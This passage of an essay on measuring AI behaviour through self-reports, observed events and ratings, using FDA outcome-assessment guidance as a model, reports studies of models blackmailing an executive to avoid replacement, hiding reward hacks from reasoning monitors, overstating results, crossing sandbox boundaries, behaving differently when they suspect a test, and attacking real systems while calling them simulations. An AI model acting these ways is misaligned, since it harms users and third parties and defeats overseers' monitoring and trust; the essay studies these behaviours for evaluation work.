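In a study by Taubenfeld and colleagues, all 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This contrast is weaker than it looks, because the comparison used only dilemmas on which fewer than 70% of human annotators agreed, so that no answer was plainly right. A model that generally favours thinking first could still recommend acting quickly in many of these dilemmas. Also, a rating of 4 out of 7 doesn't naturally correspond to any particular percentage of impulsive advice.

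The rankings are better evidence. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait than other models often did not show more of it in their advice. Within a single model, the statements it agreed with most were sometimes the ones its advice followed least. Two features of the design limit what these results show. The instructions forbade hedging, which models would otherwise often do, and the dilemmas tested the advice models give other people, which may differ from how they act as agents.

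Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tried to find out when self-reports do predict behaviour. They ran 11 models through four tasks similar to those in the earlier study and varied three things in every combination:

- The questions were either Big Five items or items about the specific task, such as how carefully the model intended to turn over cards in this game.
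- The model answered the questions and did the task in one conversation or in two separate ones.
- The runs differed either in technical settings, such as the amount of randomness, or in a persona that the model was to adopt.

For each model, the researchers calculated the correlation between its self-ratings and its behaviour over about 54 runs. A correlation of 1 would mean that behaviour rose exactly in line with the self-rating, and 0 would mean there was no linear relationship.

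Big Five items barely predicted models' behaviour, even within one conversation. On the honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking tasks, the best trait for each task had an average correlation with behaviour of 0.06 or 0.07. Task-specific items averaged 0.40 on the same tasks. People show a similar gap. Their broad traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with a specific behaviour, while their stated intentions correlate at about 0.47.

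Separating the conversations changed the results for the task-specific items, as the table shows. Its last column gives the correlation between a model's behaviour in the two arrangements under matched settings.

| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Consistency of the behaviour itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty (confidence matched to accuracy) | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
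| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The questionnaire had acted as a mild instruction, most clearly for sycophancy. Models tended to adopt the behaviour after reading questions that described it. When the task came in a fresh conversation, that instruction was absent, and the models' earlier answers did not predict their behaviour. For honesty, most of the relationship between self-report and behaviour remained, which suggests that training had shaped both.

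The figures for stereotyping are negative, meaning that a model produced more stereotyped associations in runs where it reported a stronger intention to avoid bias. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people who try hard to suppress a prejudice and show it anyway. The correlation is strong enough to have some predictive value, but an evaluator who took the answers at face value would expect less stereotyping in the runs that had more.

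Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a positive overall correlation when the conversations were separate. The correlation for Qwen 235B, which had done best in the 2025 study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

Runs that differ only in technical settings may be too alike, leaving too little variation to detect a correlation. The mildly affected patients in the walking trial lowered the reliability coefficient for a similar reason. The thirty personas help to test this explanation. They made the self-reports more stable and often more varied, but the relationship did not return in any model that had lost it.

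This study qualifies the other two. Han and colleagues used broad traits, which would have predicted specific behaviour poorly in people too, so their result can't show that models lack any connection between self-description and action. Taubenfeld and colleagues avoided that problem, but their models gave advice without the questionnaire in view. That is the harder test, and Kocielnik and colleagues also found no relationship under it for sycophancy. However, their honesty result shows that self-reports can predict behaviour. To forecast a deployed model's behaviour from a questionnaire, an evaluator needs items about that specific behaviour and needs to have tested whether the answers predict it in separate conversations.

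### Reports of internal states

Reports about a model's internal states are harder to check, because researchers usually don't know the right answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes Anthropic experiments that solve this problem by creating the state first. Researchers tell the model that they may inject "thoughts" into it, add a pattern associated with some concept to its internal activity, and ask whether it notices anything. On control trials they inject nothing, so any "yes" is a false alarm.

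*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can sometimes distinguish trials with an injected concept from control trials and name the concept. In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and identified it as related to text in capitals. It did so before its text showed any trace of the concept, so it must have relied on something internal. If the concept had already leaked into its writing, the model could have worked out what had happened by reading its own words, as any outsider could.

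Small choices in the procedure affect how often a model succeeds. In the prompt for *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the researcher introduces themselves, explains the injections and asks whether the model detects one on that trial. To get credit for identification, the model has to report an injected thought about the right word or a closely related one. It gets no credit for replying that it has no thoughts or mental states and so cannot detect any. This is a sensible way to score detection, but developers may have trained the model to give that reply, so a low score could reflect trained denial rather than an inability to detect anything.

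In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found evidence of a gap between what a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters detected internally and what it reported. They injected a concept while the model processed an earlier part of the conversation, then asked about it. By default the model denied that anything had happened. They also used the logit lens, which translates a model's activity at intermediate layers into the words it would favour at that point. This showed clear signs of detection partway through the model that weakened in the final layers.

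The researchers then gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. Its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. If the document had only made the model more willing to say yes, false positives should have risen about as much as correct detections. The model also became better at identifying which of nine concepts the researchers had used. Its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about the concept, up from 0.61. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would give about 3.17 bits, so the model was still often wrong.

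These experiments show that some reports depend on internal states, at least when researchers have put those states there. They don't show that models can report on the states that ordinarily drive their behaviour, and an injected pattern is an unusual thing to detect. They also don't settle whether having such a state involves any subjective experience. The Anthropic paper cautions that it is unclear how philosophers' definitions of introspection should apply to these mechanisms.

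### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Evaluators read it to learn why a model did something. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, from March 2025, tested this on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, a coding agent might alter the tests instead of fixing the program. OpenAI had GPT-4o read the reasoning that a stronger model, o3-mini, wrote while working on coding tasks. Reading this reasoning could be far more effective at detecting shortcuts than watching only o3-mini's actions and outputs.

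Developers can train a model with a monitor that penalises it whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut. OpenAI found that this could produce more capable and better-behaved agents if the training pressure was low. But the model may learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them.

Google estimated the effect of training on written reasoning by analysing an existing small run, which was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training:

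- the frequency of terms related to hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%
- features of the solutions associated with hacking rose by 26%
- the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

An evaluator who counted mentions of shortcuts would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half when it had probably grown. If the features of the solutions track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. On the same assumption, the number it did mention fell by only about 10%, so the 61% drop in mentions mostly reflects the model writing less about hacking rather than mentioning fewer hacks.

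For comparison, Google hid the reasoning in a similar run, and the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. Training on the reasoning therefore probably caused the decline, although two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a production model.

Penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can make that reasoning less reliable as a self-report, much as fining patients in a clinical trial for reporting pain would make their questionnaires less reliable. Google's stated policy is to avoid training directly against its reasoning monitors or using their outputs as a training signal. Following such a policy takes careful engineering. The forum post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that Anthropic has repeatedly trained on written reasoning by accident.

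Avoiding such training is also not enough if a model can control what its reasoning reveals. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark for it did not yet exist. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, concludes from Google's report that Argon can often defeat reasoning monitors when it has a motive to, but that this hurts its performance on hard tasks.

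A model can solve an easy task without writing out any steps, so its written reasoning is only an account of the process and could leave out anything. When a model can solve a task only by writing out the steps, the text is part of the process. It is then closer to a patient thinking aloud during a memory test than to one explaining afterwards how they remembered. Written reasoning is therefore stronger evidence about difficult plans than about simple choices. A transcript that mentions a shortcut is also stronger evidence that the model took one than a transcript without any mention is evidence that it didn't.

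### Accounts of completed work

When an agent finishes a long task, its user often reads only the summary, which can be misleading. For its October 2026 study *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

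People misjudge their own work too. The developers in METR's first trial wrongly believed that AI had made them faster, but they couldn't observe how long the same task would have taken without it. By contrast, a model writing up an experiment usually has the results or could look them up.

Under the FDA's conditions, a model's write-up is a poor measure of how well the work went, because anyone with the files can check the work more directly. The write-up is still worth scoring for a different concept of interest, how accurately the model reports to its users. An evaluator lists the claims in the write-up, checks each against the logs or a repeat run, and counts both overstatements and understatements. If nearly all the errors are overstatements, the model has a bias that users should correct for, whereas equal numbers of each indicate carelessness.

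Evaluators can fully measure the accuracy of a model's report of its test results, which is rare for a self-report, and doing so takes little work beyond the checking. The result does not generalize to other kinds of self-report. A model could describe its test results perfectly and still be unable to explain why it chose one approach over another.

### Welfare interviews

In a welfare interview, an evaluator asks a model about states that could matter morally for the model's own sake, such as whether abusive users distress it or whether it would prefer to stop a task. Of all model self-reports, the answers are the closest to a patient's report of pain, because if a model has experiences, perhaps nobody else has direct access to them.

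The main argument for interviewing models about their experiences is that their answers may be the only direct evidence available. Doctors take a patient's report of pain seriously even though they can't verify it. Interviewing a model that has no experiences wastes a little time, but if a model does have them and nobody asks, developers could cause harm on a very large scale without knowing it. The introspection experiments add some support, because they show that a model's reports about itself can depend on its internal states.

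One argument against relying on models' self-reports is that models learn to talk from text in which people describe their feelings, so a model would produce convincing descriptions of distress whether or not it felt any. People also learn such words from others, but there are two independent reasons to believe them that don't apply to models. People have similar nervous systems, and they show pain before they can speak.

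Developers can also train a model to deny having feelings or to express uncertainty about them. A trained denial is no better evidence than a trained claim, so this argument doesn't support confidence that models feel nothing. The model's answer provides little evidence either way unless the evaluator knows how the developer trained the model.

It is also unclear whether a model's answers describe the model itself or one of the many characters it can adopt. Kocielnik and colleagues found that personas changed models' self-descriptions without making them better predictors of behaviour. An interview might record the preferences of a character that lasts only until the conversation ends.

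The most serious problem is that welfare interviews have no control trials. Researchers studying pain can give patients an effective painkiller and see whether their ratings fall. Researchers studying a model could inject a pattern associated with distress and see whether the model reports distress. If it did, that would show that the report depends on the pattern, but not that the pattern feels like anything to the model.

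Welfare interviews meet the FDA's condition about access if models have experiences at all, but there is not yet good evidence that they meet its condition about reliable reporting. Evaluators can instead measure behaviour, as the FDA advises for toddlers in pain, by letting a model end a conversation or choose between tasks and recording its choices. The score then describes those choices and does not show whether the model suffers. An evaluator who then stated that the model was content would be making a proxy report.

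But models differ from toddlers in a way that makes interviews worth continuing. Behaviour is enough to guide a toddler's treatment because nobody doubts that toddlers can feel pain. It is unclear whether models have any feelings to report, and observing which tasks a model chooses doesn't address that question. Interviews can at least suggest what to investigate, and records from successive models would show when the answers change. A sudden change after a new training method would be a reason to examine the training before drawing conclusions about welfare.

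### Which clinical checks carry over

In a cognitive interview, researchers ask patients what they think each question means and how they arrived at their answers. Asking a model what a question means works reasonably well, and the evaluator can reword any question the model restates wrongly. Asking how it arrived at its answer is much less useful, because the reply is another self-report and raises the same doubts as the first. The FDA also advises against double-barrelled questions, so "Are you distressed, and would you like to stop?" would be a bad question for a welfare interview.

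Evaluators also need to remove questions that make no sense for a model. Taubenfeld and colleagues began with 260 statements and dropped 105 that they could not turn into advice, such as one about sweating when anxious. They had three people check that each remaining statement matched its dilemma. To test the checkers' attention, they secretly shuffled the statements for 100 dilemmas, and the rejection rate rose from 8% to 87%. Developers of patient questionnaires could use the same test.

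Repeating a questionnaire is easier with models than with patients. A model in a fresh conversation has no memory of its previous answers, so an evaluator can repeat the questionnaire dozens of times under different settings without waiting weeks between sessions. However, agreement between runs does not show that the answers are accurate. The man with dementia who gives the same wrong answer about his money in March and in May would also score well on test-retest reliability. In the study by Kocielnik and colleagues, self-ratings on sycophancy had a correlation of 0.59 between the two arrangements, while the correlation for the behaviour itself was −0.02.

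The FDA wants patients to report symptoms as they occur, because recall introduces errors. A model in a new conversation has no memory at all of earlier work unless it has the files, so evaluators have to ask about its reasoning and completed work in the original conversation. A questionnaire meant to predict behaviour has to be given in a separate conversation, because the questions may otherwise influence the behaviour.

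The most important check on a model's self-reports is to reword the questions, because its answers can depend heavily on how someone asks. The FDA warns that even a person who only helps a patient fill in a form may affect the responses, and it asks for a standard procedure. Evaluators can go further by asking the same question in several ways, including reversed versions in which agreement means the opposite. If a model agrees both that it is cautious and that it is reckless, evaluators can learn little from its ratings.

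A model whose answers change with the wording of a question may still be reliable under some wordings. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues saw positive answers rise from 0.3% with one introduction to 39.9% with another. A sponsor would probably abandon a patient questionnaire that varied this much, but their control trials showed that the second wording was much better. Evaluators should therefore test different wordings on cases where they already know the right answer. They have no such cases for distress, so if two wordings produce different answers, they can't tell which to believe.

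## What observers record in agentic scenarios and in deployment

The FDA uses the example of a child who itches to distinguish observation from proxy report. If the child is too young to answer, a caregiver can report how often the child scratches, because scratching is visible. The FDA strongly discourages asking the caregiver to rate how badly the child itches, because the caregiver would have to guess.

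The difference often depends on how a question is worded. The FDA considers it acceptable to ask a parent how often, in the last hour, they saw the child holding their stomach, but not how severe the child's pain was. A request to rate the child's tiredness is also a proxy item, though most parents would readily answer it.

Similarly, if an AI agent deleted a user's files and then wrote that all was well, people who read the record may be tempted to rate how deceptive the model wanted to be rather than record what it did. The table pairs some questions about observable events with proxy questions that an evaluator might ask instead.

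| Observable event | Proxy report |
|---|---|
| How many files did the agent delete outside its assigned folder? | How little did the model care about the user's other files? |
| How many times did the agent report that a test had passed when the log shows a failure? | How deceptive did the model want to be? |
| Did the agent use a password that the task had not given it? | How eager was the model to break the rules? |
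| How many commands did the agent run after the user told it to stop? | How much did the model resent the interruption? |

Two readers with the same record should give the same answers to the questions on the left, but they would have to guess at the model's motives or feelings to answer those on the right.

An agent might delete a file because it mistyped a path or because it wanted to hide a mistake it had made, and the two call for different remedies. Evaluators can count deletions without guessing why they happened, and test the explanations separately. For example, they could change the scenario so that the deletion no longer hides anything and see whether the agent deletes the file less often.

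The FDA also separates counting behaviours from explaining them. In its hypothetical trial with children aged 2 to 5, parents only count behaviours, and a pilot study provides the evidence that those behaviours are informative about the symptom.

### From a scenario to a count

Suppose a company wants to know whether a coding agent deletes files that it should leave alone. An evaluation might go as follows.

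1. Scenario: The evaluator writes a situation and a request. A user asks the agent to free 10 GB of disk space by clearing one folder, but the folder holds only 6 GB. The agent can't finish the job without looking elsewhere or going back to the user.
2. Tools: The agent can list, open and delete files anywhere on a simulated disk, and it can send the user messages.
3. Run: The model works until it stops or has taken 50 actions. The evaluator then restores the disk and starts again.
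4. Transcript: Software saves every command, its result and everything the model wrote.
5. Event definition: Before reading any transcripts, the evaluator defines an event as deleting a file outside the folder without the user's permission. The definition has to settle awkward cases, such as overwriting a file with an empty one.
6. Count: A script marks each run that contains at least one event, and the evaluator divides the number of marked runs by the total.

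The evaluator counts runs because a single run in which the agent wipes 40 files would otherwise look like 40 separate failures.

Now suppose that the evaluator completes 300 runs and finds no events. The true rate could still be above zero. If each run has a probability *p* of containing an event, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in 300 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

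(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The data are therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 1% per run. When no event occurs, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs. If users started 100,000 similar sessions a day, a 1% rate would mean 1,000 sessions a day with wrongly deleted files. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, the evaluator would need about 30,000 runs without an event.

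Even the 1% figure assumes that the runs are independent and that the script catches every event. If the 300 runs are 30 scenarios repeated ten times each, and the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, there are only 30 independent observations and the bound rises to 9.5%. If the script catches only 80% of events, the 1% bound rises to about 1.2%. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, accounted for missed events when it counted attempts to cheat in its tests. It checked its automated monitor against examples of cheating that people had identified, and it treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

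The bound also applies only to situations like those the evaluator sampled. Three hundred runs of clearing disks provide almost no information about how the agent would handle payroll, and more of the same runs would not help.

The FDA's advice on choosing observers applies well to AI agents. The FDA suggests keeping the same observer throughout a trial, setting a minimum amount of contact between observer and patient, and recording who made each report. Similarly, people evaluating an AI agent can set a minimum share of its activity that the logs must cover, use the same monitor for every model in a comparison, and record the monitor's version. If the monitor changed between models, a new model might appear to misbehave more often only because the monitor had improved.

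### Scenarios built to tempt a model

According to UK AISI, finding out whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance is a significantly harder scientific problem than finding out what it can do. Waiting for misbehaviour could take a very long time, so researchers usually build scenarios designed to elicit it.

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's best-known study of this kind, tested 16 models from several developers as agents inside fictional companies. In one scenario, the model read company emails showing that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. The researchers counted the runs in which the model tried to blackmail him. Out of 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96%, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

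Sending a blackmail email is an observable event, and the study showed that models from several companies would send one without being asked. But the 96% rate comes from one carefully built scenario. The researchers deliberately left the model few other ways to protect itself and placed the compromising information where the model would find it. They also reported knowing of no such behaviour in real deployments. The rate can be used to compare models on the same scenario or to check whether a new instruction reduces blackmail, but not to estimate how often AI office assistants blackmail people.

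Developers can also make a model look safer by reporting only some scenarios. A developer that tries 50 scenarios and publishes the ten in which its model behaved well will report a low rate of bad behavior, even if every count is correct. Evaluators can guard against this by fixing the list of scenarios in advance and reporting results for all of them.

Automated auditing makes it practical to try many more situations. Fronsdal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built Petri, an open-source tool in which one model audits another. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences. The auditor model plays the user, makes up the results of any tools the target model calls, and can go back to an earlier point to try a different approach. A judge model scores the finished transcripts, so the scores are ratings rather than counts. In a pilot with 111 descriptions and 14 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5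 and GPT-5 had roughly the lowest overall scores for misaligned behaviour.

The pilot also tested whether models would report wrongdoing by the organisation they worked for. Some did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. A count of these reports would therefore measure something other than concern about harm, perhaps how closely the situation resembled a whistleblower story.

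The auditor adapts to what the target does, so two models given the same description may end up in quite different conversations. This helps the auditor find faults but makes it harder to compare how often each model shows them. Once an auditor has found a fault, a fixed scenario is better for measuring it.

UK AISI used staged scenarios to test whether models acting as research agents inside an AI company would carry on with sabotage. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. UK AISI advises caution about these figures because its scenarios covered only some kinds of misbehaviour and models increasingly recognise when they are in a test.

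### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it may be in a test. Patients in a drug trial know they are in one, and some probably walk a little faster when they are timed. If this happens in both groups, it has a limited effect on the comparison between them. It is a bigger problem when predicting what a model will do in ordinary use, because the model may behave differently when it detects a test.

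In the blackmail study, Lynch, Wright and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. It attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. The researchers did not assign those beliefs at random, so something else in a run may have made both blackmail and a belief in the scenario more likely. A model might also call a situation a test because it has already decided not to act.

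A model's open statements are a poor guide to how often it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites UK AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%, so an evaluator who searched transcripts for the word "test" would have concluded that awareness was falling when it had risen.

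According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. The share was highest in scenarios about resisting shutdown, working with a lot of autonomy or discovering unethical conduct. These scenarios probably look the most like tests, and they are also the ones evaluators most need the model to take seriously.

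Anthropic's automated audit of the later Mythos 5.2 used a stricter definition. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the evidence linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

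These figures come from a forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The criticism is fair, because if awareness influenced a choice in 43% of transcripts, readers need to know whether it made the model more or less careful.

Researchers could measure the effect by writing two versions of each scenario with the same temptation, one of which has more signs of a test. They would assign runs to the versions at random and compare the event counts. Complete masking, which would hide the test from the model, would be better, but nobody knows how to guarantee it for a model that looks for signs of a test.

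### The results for Mythos 5.2

A low count can be hard to interpret, as Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 show. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which has stronger safeguards against misuse (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic ran it through more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, that the company had deliberately weakened. Most of the tasks could be solved only by leaving the sandbox, so a model that respected the boundary would fail them. An event was counted when the model used credentials or files placed outside the sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the rates.

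| Model | Share of scenarios in which it crossed the boundary |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 clearly behaved better than Mythos 5 in this sandbox. With this many scenarios, the fall from 39% to 3.1% can't plausibly be due to chance, though the difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 easily could be.

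However, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering the possibility is weaker than believing it, and the figure comes from UK AISI's own test, so it may not hold for Anthropic's sandbox. If it does, only 4% of the scenarios would show what the model does when it does not consider that it might be in a test. The overall crossing rate of 3.1% is consistent with a rate in those scenarios anywhere from zero, if none of the boundary crossings happened there, to about 78% (3.1 ÷ 4), if all of them did.

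These two results therefore don't show how often Mythos 5.2 would cross a boundary in ordinary use. They also don't show that the model behaved well because it suspected a test. Better training could have produced the same fall in boundary crossings, and suspicion doesn't reliably keep models inside a boundary. Mythos 5 crossed the boundary in 39% of scenarios, although Anthropic reported significant rates of evaluation awareness in that model too.

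Anthropic could separate these explanations by publishing the crossing rate for transcripts with and without signs of awareness, or better, by varying those signs at random. It acknowledges that the suspicion makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. It rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, drawing also on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, external testing and interpretability research.

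### When a model is wrong about its setting

Models can also mistake a real setting for a test. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four began as cybersecurity exercises in which the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

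In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly described the environment as a simulation in its written reasoning.

Observers can agree on what happened here and still disagree about what it means. Most of the fault lies with the people who set up the exercise if the model was honestly mistaken, but the model shares the fault if it had good evidence that the systems were real and carried on anyway. Anthropic's first report, in July, leaned towards an honest mistake because the models' reasoning suggested one. In clinical terms, this was a proxy report based on a self-report. In September the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based solely on what the model said.

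Anthropic then took the results of Mythos 5's commands from the transcript and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly recognised such signs only three times, or after about 1% of its actions. So Mythos 5 could interpret the evidence correctly but mostly didn't do so during the task.

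The researchers also edited the transcript at the point where the model was about to commit to the upload, then let it continue many times. When they added evidence that the target was real, the share of continuations in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still went ahead about 45% of the time, as it had before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package as planned, but in 22% of those continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

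In these experiments, the researchers changed one thing and counted what the model did next. This lets an evaluator study a possible motive without guessing at it or rating how sincere the model was. The experiments are limited because the edited transcripts already contained misbehaviour, which may have encouraged more of it, and because other models did much of the classifying. Anthropic is more confident in its comparisons between conditions than in any single rate.

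In another of these experiments, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the task's limits was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three turns since the reminder. An agent's earlier actions affect its later ones, so an evaluator counting events can't treat the steps of one run as independent observations.

Two other incidents show that similar events can have different explanations. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional one. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Adding clues about whether the target was real had made little difference to Mythos 5. A count of attacks on real systems would group the two models together, although they would probably need different remedies.

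An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it identified the systems as real. But when Anthropic reran the transcript from earlier points, the model kept attacking in most of the continuations, so the stop in the original run may have been luck.

The wrong belief also makes later tests hard to interpret. In a simulated version of one of the exercises, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. In a replication of the Mythos 5 incident, the two newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was a simulation. They were right about that this time, so the test can't show what they would have done on the real internet.

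The same problem arose in a separate incident, in which UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35% if the runs were independent). Newer models behaved better in follow-up tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being tested explains the difference.

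In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend against disregarding harm that a model does after concluding that its surroundings are fake, even though cybersecurity exercises ask models to attack simulated targets. They recreated the UK AISI exercise in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it targeted weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers.

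The recommendation to treat bad behaviour in a suspected simulation as important evidence seems right to the extent that the model has poor reasons for suspecting a simulation. Good behaviour in a suspected test is weaker evidence, because the suspicion may have caused it.

The incidents also show how easily events can go uncounted. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious. Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's reasoning. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that its environment was simulated. A monitor that counts events should therefore decide what happened from the actions and their effects. Even that is becoming harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill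 and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### Records from ordinary use

A record of a deployed agent's work is closer to a parent's log than any test scenario, because the tasks, users and consequences are real. Deployment also provides far more observations. An event that occurs once in 100,000 sessions would almost certainly not appear in 300 test runs, but would appear about ten times in a million sessions. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that controlling advanced models should depend less on tests before release and more on staged deployment and live monitoring.

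Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how people use the company's coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Experienced users interrupted the agent more often, probably because they let it work and step in when something looks wrong, while new users approve actions one by one and have less need to interrupt. An evaluator who counted each interruption as an agent error would have concluded that the agent performed worse for experienced users. The number of interruptions depends on users' habits, even though the log records each one accurately.

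Comparing models using deployment records has a similar weakness, because if people give their hardest jobs to the newest model, it may cause more accidents than an older model that only handles easy ones. A staged scenario avoids this by giving both models the same job. Deployment records can also describe users' behavior instead of the model's. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) draws on live use, but it documents what malicious users tried to do with Claude, so it can't be used to estimate how often Claude misbehaves on its own.

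Privacy limits what observers can record, and some harms never appear in the log. If an agent gives a user bad advice and the user acts on it a week later, the transcript may look ordinary. The parent's log has the same limitation, since a child may scratch all night while the parent is asleep.

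## Ratings by expert graders and model judges

A parent can count how often a child scratches, but grading the rash takes training. In the FDA's hypothetical trial for a skin disease, patients report their own pain, itching and daily functioning, while clinicians judge how severe the lesions are. The clinicians' grades add information, but the sponsor has to show that they correspond to the severity of patients' symptoms.

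AI evaluators also need judgement for only some questions. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) contrasts checking the arithmetic in a drug dose, which a script can do, with checking a note by an AI scribe, a system that writes up medical appointments. A clinician or a model judge has to read the note against the evidence to decide whether it captures what mattered, such as why a patient stopped taking a medicine.

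### Readings, ratings and global assessments

Powers and colleagues divide clinicians' assessments into three kinds. They don't discuss AI, so the last column of the table extends their scheme.

| Kind | What the rater does | Clinical example | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Answers yes or no to a defined question | Is this joint swollen? | Does the agent's summary leave out a failed test? |
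| Rating | Chooses from at least three levels, or measures on a continuous scale | How large is the infected patch of skin? | How serious is the security flaw in this code, from 0 to 4? |
| Global assessment | Gives an overall verdict without defined criteria | Has the patient improved? | Which of these two answers is better? |

Doctors make global assessments every day, and these can pick up benefits or harms that nobody thought to ask about. But Powers and colleagues consider these assessments inadequate as the main evidence in a trial, because nobody can tell what went into them.

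One trial compared two antibiotics for flare-ups of chronic bronchitis. Clinicians gave an overall verdict on whether symptoms had improved enough to stop antibiotics, and also rated each symptom separately. Almost half of the patients who counted as failures on the symptom ratings counted as successes on the overall verdict. The new drug was 1.0 percentage point ahead on the overall verdict and 2.2 points behind on the symptom ratings. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the mismatches were more common in one group than the other. Randomisation can't prevent this imbalance, because raters make these errors after patients have been assigned to groups.

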